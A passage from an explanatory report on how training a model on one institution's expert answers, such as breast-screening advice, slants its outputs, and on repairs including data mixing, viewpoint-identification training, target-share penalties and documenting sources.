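A varied set of answers may still miss the dispute that matters. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in Community Alignment differed on points such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. For breast screening, a team should ask directly for the relevant contrast, such as one answer that prioritizes finding cancer early and another that prioritizes avoiding false alarms. A doctor then has to check that both are accurate. The team can use Movva and colleagues' method to confirm that the answers differ as intended.

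The team must also avoid telling raters to grade answers by how well they agree with one institution's statement, or the added variety will only teach the model to favour that institution.

### Repairs after the answers are written

A team that already has a one-sided dataset can mix in other data. Graham and colleagues tested this by adding 200 ordinary answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks to each set of 200 slanted economics answers. The left-leaning copy's average shift on other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.10 but remained statistically significant in all ten subjects. The right-leaning copy's average shift almost disappeared, at −0.02, and was significant only for the environment and science.

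Graham and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because GPT-4.1 already leaned slightly left, so the right-leaning answers ran against that lean and lost more of their effect when diluted. If that is correct, mixing will help least when the base model already favours the source institution's framing. A base model could easily favour the framing in the American Cancer Society's advice on breast screening.

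The test also measured only how far the slant spread to other subjects. There is no reason to expect answers about programming to change what a model writes about mammograms. Mixing can also make narrow training harder to detect from a model's activations, so a team should check the answers themselves, before and after mixing.

Another repair aims to restore the model's ability to present a different view on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that one-sided training can damage this ability. They trained three models to choose the same side every time in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when told to follow the opposite principle, and they became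 worse at recognising which option matched that principle.

Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the Llama model only to identify which answer expressed which view. Both abilities rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the model mostly kept its trained default. Similar wording in the two tasks may have contributed to the recovery, and the training was deliberately extreme. Still, a team with paired answers could make such exercises with very little work, by showing the model two answers and asking which one follows the Task Force. This would help a woman who asks for the Task Force's view, but not one who doesn't know that another view exists.

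The same study proposes a way to change the default too. Developers set a target share for each viewpoint and penalise the model for straying from it. In the ideal solution, each viewpoint's share is proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary training would produce answers favouring two-yearly screening 95% of the time, the target is 50%, and α is 0.5. The odds fall from 19 to 1 to √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, so the share falls to 81%. Preliminary tests in two settings moved a small Llama model towards its target. For medical advice, though, varying the recommendation from one answer to the next is less useful than explaining the choice within each answer.

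### Recording the sources

If the experts noted their sources as they worked, the team can publish those notes with the dataset, along with the share of answers on each subject that drew on each institution. The documentation should also explain who chose the sources and why, including whether a licence limited the choice.

Publishing this information takes little work, and it lets a later developer add answers from a neglected institution, or remove one institution's answers and retrain. Publishing it doesn't change the model by itself, and no experiment seems to have tested whether it leads to less inherited framing.

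The preference dataset HH-RLHF doesn't separate ratings by rater, so nobody can use it to study how one person's choices differ from another's. When Zhang and colleagues compared Community Alignment with two older datasets, they had to write "Unknown" for the number of conversations each person had rated in HH-RLHF. Similarly, if an expert-written dataset has no source field, nobody can use it to study how examples drawn from one institution's sources differ from those drawn from another's.

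### When one source is enough

One source is acceptable if either of these conditions holds:

- The model speaks for the institution, users can see that it does, and their questions concern the institution's own rules or products.
- Experts have answered about 100 randomly chosen questions from a second, independent institution's materials, and reviewers from outside both institutions have found no difference that would change what a user decides.

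If the reviewers find no such difference in 100 questions, probably fewer than 3% of all questions have one, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If neither condition holds, the team should use sources from at least two institutions. If it can get only one institution's sources, it should name that institution in every answer and have experts write some examples that explain where other institutions disagree.
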